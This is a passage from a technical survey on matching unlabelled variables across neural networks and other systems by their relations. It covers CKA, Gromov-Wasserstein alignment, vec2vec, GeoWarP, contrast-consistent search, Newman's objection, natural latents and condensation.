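This works only because the three distances differ. If the distances A–B and B–C were both 2, and so were p–q and q–r, B would still match q, but nothing would distinguish A from C. A label for either would settle which is which. The unit h5 from the toy network has the same problem, because reversing the order of the sums from 0 to 18 preserves every distance. Counting how often each value occurs doesn't help either, because two random digits are as likely to add up to 3 as to 15.

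Proofs establish when a match is unique, but measured distances contain errors. If the distance from A to B is 1.9 and from B to C is 2.1, a small error in each could make the wrong match look better than the right one.

### Scoring a match and searching for one

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) measures how well two systems agree when the investigator already knows, or has guessed, which items correspond. Let X be a table with one row per item and one column per unit, and let Y be the same for the other system, with the items in the same order. After subtracting each column's average,

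CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The numerator is large when the units of one system vary together with the units of the other, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. CKA also has a reading in terms of relations. Take the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which measures how similar those two items are, and do the same for Y. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two resulting tables of similarities.

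CKA can compare systems with different numbers of units, and rotating either system or rescaling it evenly leaves the score unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a score that ignores every reversible linear change cannot tell representations apart once there are at least as many units as inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) applies this result to comparisons between models. One might otherwise prefer such a score, since a linear probe could undo any of those changes.

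CKA can be high even when individual items are matched wrongly. In the example, the items lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3, and the correct match has a CKA of 1. Swapping A and C gets two of the three items wrong but still gives a CKA of 0.86.

*Gromov-Wasserstein* matching searches for the correspondence itself. It looks for the assignment T that minimises

Σ (D_ik − D′_jl)² T_ij T_kl,

where the sum runs over all items i and k in one system and all items j and l in the other. D_ik is the distance between i and k, D′_jl is the distance between j and l, and T_ij is the share of the total weight that goes from i to j. The shares leaving an item must add up to that item's weight, as must the shares arriving at one. For a one-to-one match between equally weighted items, this is the mismatch in the table times a constant. Fractional shares also make it possible to compare systems with different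 numbers of items.

The search quickly becomes harder as the number of items grows. Three items can be matched in 6 ways, and 93 items in about 10^144. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, note that the general problem is NP-hard and that even a commercial solver failed with fewer than 30 items. Programs therefore start from many guesses, improve each step by step and keep the result with the lowest mismatch they find, which may not be the lowest possible.

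In the same work, the agreement between vision and language models fell steadily as the researchers shuffled more of the correct pairs of images and captions. Untrained networks showed the same fall, so the fall is not evidence that training gave the two models the same concepts.

### Aligning concepts and colours

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested whether real concepts have relations distinctive enough for this to work. They built three sets of concept vectors, one each from text, images and audio, and computed the similarity of every pair of concepts within each set. They could score any proposed match between two sets by the correlation between the two lists of similarities.

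More accurate matches generally had higher scores, but only when there were many concepts. With 10 concepts shared by text and images, the rank correlation between score and accuracy was 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding concepts makes labelling by hand more work but makes matching by relations easier, because each new concept gives every other concept one more relation that may distinguish it.

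Some wrong matches still scored higher than the correct one, especially in small sets. Swapping two concepts from the same group, such as two fruits, lowered the score by only 0.16% on average, compared with 1.31% for concepts from different groups, such as a fruit and a musical instrument. A relational match therefore identifies an item's general category more reliably than the item itself. Adding a third system helped a little. Roads and Love measured how well the correct match scored relative to the wrong ones on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 10 concepts the third system raised this measure from 0.50 to 0.61.

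These results show that the relations contain a usable signal, but not that a program could find the correct match, because Roads and Love sampled matches of known accuracy instead of searching for the best one. Most of their analysis also used vectors built from human annotations rather than raw images, so human concepts had already shaped both systems.

Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, searched for a way to match colours between people and language models using only similarity ratings. The human ratings came from 426 people with typical colour vision and covered pairs drawn from 93 colours. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated the same pairs, with each colour given as a numerical code. The researchers ran Gromov-Wasserstein matching 500 times for each comparison, kept the solution with the lowest mismatch, and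 used the colours' identities only to check the answer. Random matching would pair 1.08% of the colours correctly on average.

| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour space | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour space | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

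LAB and RGB are standard formulas that turn a colour into three coordinates. LAB's correlation with human judgements is almost as high as GPT-4's, yet it gives the wrong match for 89 of the 93 colours. A correlation can be high because both systems place reds far from greens, even if they arrange the individual reds differently. GPT-3.5 falls somewhere between LAB and GPT-4, since many of its wrong matches paired a colour with a similar one.

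Kawakita and colleagues compared people with GPT-4's answers, not its activations. Their result shows that relations alone can identify items almost perfectly when two systems are similar enough, but it does not locate a variable for colour inside the model.

### Translating between models without pairs

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a model produces to represent a whole text or image. Two models give the same text very different embeddings, so someone who has only the embeddings from an unknown model cannot interpret them with tools made for another model. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that learns to translate between two models' embeddings without seeing any text embedded by both.

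Two networks, F₁ and F₂, translate in opposite directions. Training pushes them to meet several conditions. A second model trained to tell translated embeddings from the target model's real ones should be unable to do so. Translating there and back should return the original embedding, so training penalises ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖². This condition is too weak by itself, because any invertible F₁ would satisfy it if F₂ were its inverse. Training therefore also penalises changes in the similarities between pairs of embeddings, and errors when an embedding passes through the shared part of the system and back into its own space.

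Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two separate sets of a million short texts. They then translated new embeddings and looked for the correct counterpart of each among 8,192 candidates. For 14 of the 20 combinations of models, comparing the untranslated embeddings almost never found the counterpart, but the translated embedding was closest to it between 82% and 100% of the time. This is a privacy risk because a leaked database of embeddings can reveal information about the original documents even if nobody knows which model made the embeddings.

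The translations were less dependable on medical records, a different kind of text. With one combination of models, they matched the right candidate only 1% of the time, although with another they did so 100% of the time. Training was also unstable, and Jha and colleagues reported the best of several runs.

GeoWarP, which Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, published in October 2026, attempts the harder task of matching images to text. It looks for a rotation W of the image embeddings x and a matching T to the text embeddings y that together minimise

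Σ T_ij ‖W x_i − y_j‖².

If the matching were known, a standard formula would give the best rotation, and if the rotation were known, a standard algorithm would give the best matching. GeoWarP alternates between the two. From a random start this goes almost nowhere, so the program first makes a rough match as follows:

1. Draw a random sample from each system and group each sample into 30 clusters.
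2. Match the cluster centres in the way that gives the highest linear CKA.
3. Repeat this 30 times with new samples and average the results.
4. Use the average to guess a match for each individual item.

Schnaus and colleagues tested GeoWarP on 21 combinations of vision and language models, using a dataset of captioned photographs. They gave it no images paired with their captions. For each image, they measured the share of candidate captions that were closer to it than its true caption was. This normalised rank error averaged 0.154, where chance gives 0.5 and a perfect match gives 0. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, has an error of 0.0006. Among 10,000 captions, on average about 1,540 would rank ahead of the correct one with GeoWarP, and about 6 with CLIP.

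GeoWarP still works when the images and captions come from different datasets, though its average error rises to 0.236. So it does not depend on a hidden pairing between the two sets. It also seems more reliable than vec2vec. On text embeddings, GeoWarP's average error rounded to zero, whereas vec2vec's was 0.41 across all runs, not just the best ones.

An alignment with an error of 0.154 is accurate enough to identify broad categories. When Schnaus and colleagues used the alignment to sort photographs into ten classes, they classified 47.4% correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. The alignment mostly captured the type of scene and the general kind of object. An investigator could use such an alignment to find which region of a vision model's activations corresponds to food or to vehicles. It would not identify the activation that belongs to a particular caption, and it would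 probably miss fine distinctions within a category, such as that between a lie and an honest mistake.

An investigator also cannot tell from unpaired data whether the match has worked. Across models from seven scientific fields, CKA explained 69% of the variation in GeoWarP's error, but computing CKA requires matched items. At least a few pairs are therefore worth obtaining, because they allow the investigator to check the match and can also improve it greatly. In one combination of models, other methods needed 100 to 500 pairs to equal what GeoWarP achieved with none. When every method had the same pairs, up to 20, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than that of the best alternative.

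### How model size inflates agreement

Matching by relations would be easier if capable models all approached one common representation, as the Platonic representation hypothesis proposes. Some of the evidence for the hypothesis was that CKA between vision and language models rises with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* showed that CKA can rise with size even when two models have nothing in common.

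One cause of high CKA scores between unrelated systems is width, the number of units in a layer. Suppose two systems of widths d₁ and d₂ contain independent random numbers and are compared on n inputs. The true covariance between a unit in one system and a unit in the other is zero, but the covariance measured in a finite sample will be slightly off. CKA squares these errors, so they add up instead of cancelling out, and their expected total is d₁d₂/(n − 1). If both widths equal d, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated systems would score about 0.11 at a width of 128, 0.50 at 1,024 and 0.80 at 4,096.

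The other cause is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

The remedy is to shuffle the items in one system, which destroys any real correspondence, and recompute the score many times. Each shuffle must apply to all layers in the same way, and the investigator must take the maximum over layers each time if the reported score is a maximum. Let τ be the level that only 5% of the scores exceed when nothing corresponds. The corrected score is

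max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0),

where s is the original score. For example, a CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and a CKA of 0.5 becomes 0.

With this correction, much of the apparent convergence disappeared. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. But the correlation between *neighbour overlap* and ability stayed near 0.85. Neighbour overlap is the share of an item's k nearest neighbours in one system that are also among its k nearest in the other. The overlap expected by chance is only k/(n − 1), or about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, and does not depend on the model's width.

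Models appear to agree about more than close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* points out that CKA differs from neighbour overlap both in covering the whole dataset and in depending on numerical similarities. To separate these differences, the study linked all the items in each system into the shortest possible network without loops, then counted the links that the two networks shared. This compares the whole dataset but ignores the lengths of the links. All 204 pairs of models agreed more than expected by chance after the same correction, and agreement generally grew with model size.

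The study then reduced the weight of each shared link according to how much its length differed between the models. At a setting where a 10% difference cuts a link's weight to about 0.39, only 35% of the original agreement remained for the whole network, and 39% for close neighbours. A stricter test inevitably lowers agreement, but agreement also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, so the models seem to converge more on which items are related than on how far apart they are.

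This seems to conflict with GeoWarP, where broad clusters matched better than close neighbours did. The size of the dataset may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues cite a finding by Koepke and colleagues that neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger datasets if k stays fixed, but remains stable if k grows in proportion. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are already a fairly broad group, about 1% of the data. Models may agree about which 1% of the data an item belongs with, but agree much less about its few closest neighbours in a set of millions.

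*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* points out that two systems can also agree on one kind of input and differ on another. Anyone claiming that two systems' relations match should therefore state which inputs they compared and which differences don't affect the score.

### Matched features and their effects

Even correctly matched variables can play different causal roles in their respective models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this.

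They trained a single sparse autoencoder on four language models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share one list of features. During training the models read the same texts, and the features that are active for one model must also help reconstruct the activations of the others. Each feature therefore has a corresponding direction in every model. The training needs matched texts, so this is not blind matching like GeoWarP, but it needs no human labels.

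The matched features respond to very similar things. Ognev and colleagues took 90 features and had a separate description of each written for each of the four models, based on the feature's strongest activations in that model. For 88 of the 90, all four descriptions named the same concept.

To compare effects, they added each of 280 features to the activations of each model in turn and recorded the 30 tokens whose likelihood increased the most. The median overlap of these lists between models was 0.19 for matched features and 0.00 for mismatched ones. So matched features have related effects, though the lists were far from identical. The true agreement may be higher, because the overlap counts only identical strings. For example, a feature for geological layers promoted words such as "sedimentary" in one model and their Chinese equivalents in another. But the researchers had selected features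 that all the models used and that had correlated activations, so a typical feature may agree less.

Another measure, of how strongly a feature influences the output, had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. In a small steering test, 12 features shifted all four models towards the intended concepts on average, but the features that detected particular tokens, such as the names of months, never did. Ognev and colleagues conclude that functional alignment is partial. An investigator who knows what a feature does in one model has a good hypothesis about its counterpart in another, but still has to test it.

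### Searching by logical relations

The relations between items can also be logical. If a model represents whether statements are true, its variable for truth should take opposite values for a statement and its negation. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) used this constraint to search for such a variable without labels. Such a method would be useful when people don't know the right answers, or when a model's answers differ from what it internally represents as true.

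Their method, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions. It turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering "Yes" (x⁺) and one answering "No" (x⁻), and records the model's activations on both. The most obvious difference between the two groups is the final word, so the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from one group and the average "No" activation from the other. It then trains a linear probe whose output p is supposed to be the probability that a text is true. For each pair, the loss is

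[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The second term is not enough alone, because it is also zero for a probe that always outputs 0. To answer a question, the method averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻).

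The loss is the same if "true" and "false" are swapped, just as distances alone could not determine the direction of h5. In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment was more accurate. Logic can also, in principle, determine which is which. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, which would be marked true if the two values were swapped. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions in this way so that the method no longer needed any labels.

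Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. CCS was also less affected by misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

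The main objection is that many properties besides truth can satisfy the loss. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reduce it to zero. For example, a probe could give p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 for every question that mentions a cat, and the reverse for every other question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, and the method's "answer" would be whether the question mentions a cat.

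The proof doesn't show whether a linear probe can express such a rule or whether training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the CCS probes detected the added word perfectly. In another test, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. That prompt strongly encouraged the model to copy Alice by saying that everyone copies her answers. But even when the prompt only implied Alice's opinion, almost half of the CCS probes learned it on the questions it applied to.

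Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS makes much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the differences between x⁺ and x⁻ vary most. This suggests that the logical condition has little effect on CCS's predictions. The contrast pairs make some property prominent, and both methods pick out whatever is most prominent. In ordinary datasets that is often the property we are looking for, which would explain the good results of Burns and colleagues.

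Later work has made the method easier to analyse but has not removed this problem. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) replaces the loss with a linear problem that can be solved directly. It also confirms an earlier finding that models encode truth and *polarity* (whether a sentence is affirmative or negated) in the same subspace, so a single direction from that subspace could mix the two.

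*3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* lists prominent properties other than truth, including some that people cannot detect, as a likely source of failure. One proposal is to use an unsupervised method to find several candidate directions on hard questions, then choose between them using easy questions with known answers. This needs far fewer labels than training a probe, but it can only separate candidates that disagree on the easy questions.

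## When a pattern of relations is guaranteed to fix the match

Programs such as GeoWarP often find good matches, but a low mismatch does not guarantee that a match is correct. Philosophers and mathematicians have asked when relations alone can determine which hidden variable corresponds to which. Their results mostly show that relations are not enough unless we already know something more, such as which relation we are talking about or which observations two systems share.

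### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that we can know only the structure of the physical world. On this view, we know that physical events stand in relations with a certain pattern, but not what those relations are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Demopoulos and Friedman reconstruct his argument in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter*. Given any pattern and any collection with the right number of things, some relation among those things has that pattern. So if we claim only that such a relation exists, we claim little more than how many things there are.

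Suppose somebody claims that some relation links four units in a network, p, q, r and s, in a chain, like four known items linked A–B–C–D. In mathematics, a relation is just a list of pairs, so the pairs p–q, q–r and r–s make up a relation that forms such a chain. This relation exists whatever the four units do, as do relations for the other 11 chains through them and for every other pattern of links between them. The claim could therefore be false only if there were fewer than four units.

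The general proof works in the same way. Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, pairs each known item a with a different opaque item r(a), in any way at all, and then defines a relation R′ on the opaque items by the rule

R′ holds between r(a) and r(b) exactly when R holds between a and b.

R′ has the same structure as R by construction. Russell accepted the point and wrote to Newman that his original claim was "either false or trivial".

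An investigator can easily make the same mistake with a neural network. Suppose they claim that the network's outputs agree with a theory and that it contains *some* variables related as the theory describes. Philosophers call this kind of claim a Ramsey sentence: it replaces each theoretical term with "there is something that...". Demopoulos and Friedman show that if a theory is consistent and its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided the right number of things exist. So claiming that such variables exist adds almost nothing to the claim that the outputs agree with the theory. A related proof about neural networks, discussed later, shows that unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm.

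### Specifying the relation

Newman's remedy was to say which relation is meant. For example, we can map a group of people by drawing a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other. The claim that *acquaintance* links these people in a chain could easily be false, so we learn something if it is true. Matching by distances also meets this requirement, because the investigator chooses the formula for distance before looking at the pattern. The claim that three items inside a model lie at distances 2, 1 and 3 could therefore be false too. Naming the relation makes the claim informative, but the pattern may still have several matches, as when reversing a scale preserves every distance.

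Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the claim that we know only structure. On the first, we know only that some relations or other fit the theory, so Newman is right that we learn nothing beyond how many objects there are. On the second, we know a great deal, because we know how the objects are related even though we don't know which object is which. An investigator with a table of distances between unlabelled activations has this second kind of knowledge.

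Other replies try to avoid naming the relation. One is to count only real relations, as opposed to arbitrary lists of pairs. Newman showed that this excludes very little. If the pattern links one item to each of three others, we can name that item with a Latin letter and the others with Greek letters. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is then a real relation with exactly the required pattern. Another reply is to count only important relations, but we have no basis for ranking relations if we know only which things they connect. Rudolf Carnap proposed treating "founded" relations, roughly those that are natural and that people can experience, as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman find it absurd to call that concept purely logical, which seems right. Dewar (2017) argues in *Ramsey equivalence* that even with such restrictions, the Ramsey sentence would not adequately state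 a theory's structural content.

Votsis defends Russell by questioning the charge of triviality. We can work out by arithmetic that 133 + 123 = 256, but someone who counts two piles of objects and gets 256 has still learned something about the piles. Likewise, scientists discover a structure among their observations and infer that the unobserved causes share it, even though they could have derived the same structure from set theory. This seems right about the observations, but the step to the unobserved causes depends on Russell's further assumption that relations between perceptions mirror relations between their causes. That assumption introduces a specific relation, causation, so it is closer to Newman's remedy than to a refutation of his objection.

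The most useful reply for studying networks is Kleiner's *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (2024). Kleiner counts a relation only if the system has a real property that survives every change that preserves the relation and disappears under every change that breaks it. An arbitrary list of pairs will usually have no such property. Kleiner acknowledges that the changes that preserve a structure may not determine the whole structure. For example, any rearrangement that preserves "is linked to" also preserves "is not linked to", so the test could fail to distinguish the two.

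### Natural latents

Shared observations can help fix the match when the pattern of relations alone does not. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, or *latents*. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

Here is a small example, adapted from Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Two writers then each pick a word from that topic at random: "cat" or "dog" for animals, "hammer" or "saw" for tools. The observables X₁ and X₂ are the two words. The theorem uses three conditions:

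- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂.
- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: either observable alone is enough to work out the latent, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The topic is one because, once we know it, the first word gives no further clue to the second, and either word is enough to identify the topic. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. We can estimate it from any sizeable region of the gas, and distant regions are roughly independent once we know it.

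Their main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To prove this for two observables and exact conditions, let Λ be a mediator and let Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) be redundant.

1. Fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. Let q be the probability, given λ, that f₁(X₁) equals some value v. Since f₂(X₂) always equals f₁(X₁), it also equals v with probability q.
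3. By independence, both equal v with probability q². But whenever one equals v the other does as well, so this probability is also q.
4. Hence q² = q, and q is either 0 or 1.

Λ′ therefore has only one possible value given λ, so it is a function of Λ. A natural latent is redundant, so if Alice's latent is natural, any mediator Bob uses determines it.

Bob's latent can contain more information than Alice's. For example, Bob might use the first word, X₁, as his latent, which is allowed because nothing about X₁ remains uncertain once we know it. Bob's word then determines Alice's topic, but not the reverse. If both latents are natural, each determines the other.

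The same strange choice explains why Alice cannot get the guarantee from weaker conditions. X₁ and X₂ are both always mediators, so if Alice's latent is to be a function of every possible mediator, it must be a function of X₁ alone and of X₂ alone. This is exactly the redundancy condition, and mediation was already assumed for both agents. An investigator who knew more about Bob, for instance that he never uses raw observations as latents, might be able to get the guarantee from weaker conditions.

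We can apply the theorem to a network that reads X₁ and predicts X₂. Suppose everything the output uses from X₁ passes through the activations B of one layer. If the predictions match the true probabilities, B is a mediator, because the rest of X₁ could not improve the prediction once we have B. Any variable that is redundant across X₁ and X₂ is therefore a function of B. So if the network predicts the true probabilities of the second word from the first, we know before training any probe that this layer carries the topic. We don't know which units carry it or how complicated the function is. The layer could encode the topic with an arbitrary codebook, like the unit h4 from the toy network.

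### Two batches of coin flips

Variables outside toy examples rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version that allows errors, which they measure in bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average number of bits needed to specify Y to someone who already knows X. It is 0 if X determines Y, and 1 if Y is still a fair coin toss once X is known.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. She considers every value of the coin's bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias is an exact mediator because the two batches are independent given the bias. The median M of the first batch is nearly redundant because the first batch determines it exactly and the second batch usually has the same median.

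The only error comes from guessing M from the second batch. Adding up all 1,001² combinations of head counts gives an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. It is this small because a thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so M is seriously in doubt only when the bias is between about 0.47 and 0.53. That happens 6% of the time, and M then contributes up to one bit of uncertainty.

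According to the theorem, the uncertainty about M given the bias is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

H(M | bias) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough. This follows because, given the bias, the second batch X₂ provides no further information about the first:

H(M | bias) = H(M | bias, X₂) ≤ H(M | X₂) ≈ 0.058 bits.

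Approximating the head counts with a normal distribution gives an actual value of about 0.041 bits. The theorem's limit is about three times that, but still small compared with the one bit in M.

The median is not a natural latent because it does not mediate between the batches. Two batches that both have a majority of heads will still tend to have similar head counts. The bias is a better candidate because each batch gives a good estimate of it. When there are many observations, Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them into two large batches. The proven error bound grows with the number of observables, and a single flip gives little information about the bias.

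### What the theorem assumes

The exact guarantee requires the agents, such as a person and a model, to assign the same probabilities to the observables, though they may disagree about other things. They also need to divide the observables in the same way. Suppose Alice treats the two words as two observables, while Bob treats the pair as one observable and an unrelated coin toss as the other. Under Bob's division, only a constant is redundant, so the topic is no longer a natural latent. For a language model, nobody has established whether the right parts are tokens, sentences or whole documents.

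The strongest assumption is that a natural latent exists. An exact one requires f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) in every possible case, and X₁ and X₂ must be independent given that shared value. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss recorded as 0 or 1, and X₂ is a copy that is wrong 10% of the time. All four combinations can occur, so f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) must all be equal, and any redundant variable is constant. The two bits are still correlated given a constant, so there is no exact natural latent, even though the bits share 0.53 bits of information. X₁ is a mediator, but knowing X₂ still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, so X₁ is not a good approximate natural latent either.

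Many variables that interest investigators may resemble the noisy copy more than the topic. A person's intention, for example, may influence everything they write without being recoverable from any single sentence. Longer passages would help if the evidence accumulates, as it does with coin flips, but not if every passage has the same ambiguity.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by all the observables, but the world seems to contain many variables, each concerning only some of what we observe. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, introduced in 2025, deals with this case. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. Good organisation keeps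 the total amount of text fetched small whatever the visitor asks. Information that helps with several questions should therefore have its own notebook, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it twice.

In the mathematical version, each latent Y_A has a *scope* A, the set of observables to which it contributes. The latents within an observable's reach must together be enough to reconstruct that observable. For a question about a set S of observables, the *conditioned score* is

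score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all latents whose scope strictly contains A),

where the sum runs over every scope A that overlaps S. The score can never be lower than H(X_S), the information in the observables themselves. If it equals H(X_S) for every S, the condensation is *perfect*.

Kirchner's example has three words drawn from one topic, with one bit for the topic and one for each choice of word. The table compares three ways to store this information by the number of bits needed to answer questions about the words listed.

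| | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic stored with scope {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Topic stored with scope {2, 3} | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Storing the words separately repeats the topic in each one. Storing the topic with too narrow a scope avoids this for words 2 and 3, but repeats the topic when word 1 is included. Only the correct scope gives the lowest possible figure in every case.

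Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, set out Eisenstat's conditions for a perfect condensation. Every latent must be recoverable from any single observable in its scope, and any dependence between latents must run from wider scopes to narrower ones. If two models are perfect condensations of the same observables, then for any scope, the combination of the latent at that scope and all latents of wider scope in each model is a function of the same combination in the other.

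For a latent Y with scope {1, 2}, this follows from the theorem about mediators. Y can be recovered from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, so it is redundant. In the other model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given all the latents that contribute to both. Those latents together are a mediator, so they determine Y. Gillen and Chiang also show that agreement between natural latents is a special case, in which one latent contributes to every observable and whatever remains belongs to single observables.

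Eisenstat's *objectivity theorem* covers imperfect condensations. It limits how uncertain we can be about a group of latents in one model if we know a suitable, usually slightly larger, group in the other. The limit depends on how well the observables determine the latents and on how far the latents depart from the required pattern of independence. *Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes *almost perfect* condensations, in which a latent need only be recoverable from a large enough part of its scope. Suppose each observation is the sum of rolls of two biased dice, and each die contributes to many observations. We can recover a die's bias from a large number of sums, but not from a single one. If the scopes also differ enough from one another, the latents of two such models should correspond one to one. Otherwise, a few latents in one model still determine each latent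 in the other.

The two theories assume different things about the other system. Alice's guarantee holds for any mediator Bob uses, however badly organised. Condensation guarantees agreement about many variables at once, but only if both models organise them efficiently. Both theories need an agreed set of observables. Demski suggests treating these as questions of interest instead of raw observations, which gives investigators more freedom but makes the resulting concepts depend on the questions.

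A good condensation does not always exist either. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent coin tosses, and let X₃ record whether they differ. Any two of these are independent, so a latent that can be recovered from each of two variables separately must be constant. Perfect condensation would then have to store all three variables separately, which takes three bits, but the whole system contains only two bits because any two variables determine the third. Demski notes that even approximate condensation is sometimes impossible, and that the theory counts how much information must be retrieved but not how much computation is needed to use it. Eisenstat adds that objects at similar scales cause problems. For example, the position of a tree and the position of one of its branches may be too entangled to separate cleanly.

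Kirchner made a first attempt at scoring features from trained models. On artificial data with seven planted variables, SAE features got 86% of the way to the best possible score. They also scored higher than principal component analysis on the openings of children's stories. In a third test, GPT-2 read a list of words in which the first word reappeared at the end, and principal component analysis scored higher. The shared variable was which of 50 words came first. The SAE used its four yes-or-no features to detect individual words such as "gym" and "pen", while the principal components split the list more coarsely and covered more of it. On random passages of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each token separately. Kirchner suggests that token positions were the wrong way to divide such text. These tests show that the score can be used to compare features, but Kirchner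 did not test the claim that matters most here, that two representations with good scores agree.

### Recovering hidden causes from data

*Causal representation learning* studies methods that are guaranteed to recover the hidden causes of data. A hidden factor is *identifiable* if every model that fits the data perfectly and satisfies the stated assumptions must contain the same factor. These models can usually still differ in the order and scale of their factors, so even a successful method leaves the factors unlabeled.

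It might seem enough to assume that the hidden factors are independent. This does work when the data are a linear mixture of the factors and at most one factor has a normal distribution. It fails if the mixture can be any nonlinear function. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors with standard normal distributions, and let an unknown invertible function f produce the data x = f(z₁, z₂). Define

u = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and v = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

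The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. Since z₁ and z₂ can be computed from them, there is another invertible function g with x = g(u, v). Both accounts fit equally well, however much data we have. If z₁ were an object's size and z₂ its brightness, u would be high for objects that are large and bright. Any other angle of rotation gives another pair. The argument also works for continuous factors that aren't normal. We can stretch each factor's scale until it is normal, rotate the pair, and then reverse the stretching, and a sufficiently flexible mixing function can compensate for all three steps. This resembles Newman's problem, because too many pairs of variables satisfy the statement "there are two independent factors behind the data" for us to identify one pair from it.

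A second environment can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the average of z₁ rises from 0 to 1 while z₂ and the mixing function f stay the same. For each observation x, compare its probability density in the two environments. The unknown function f distorts both densities at x by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio, and so does everything about z₂. What remains is

log [p_new(x) / p_old(x)] = z₁ − ½.

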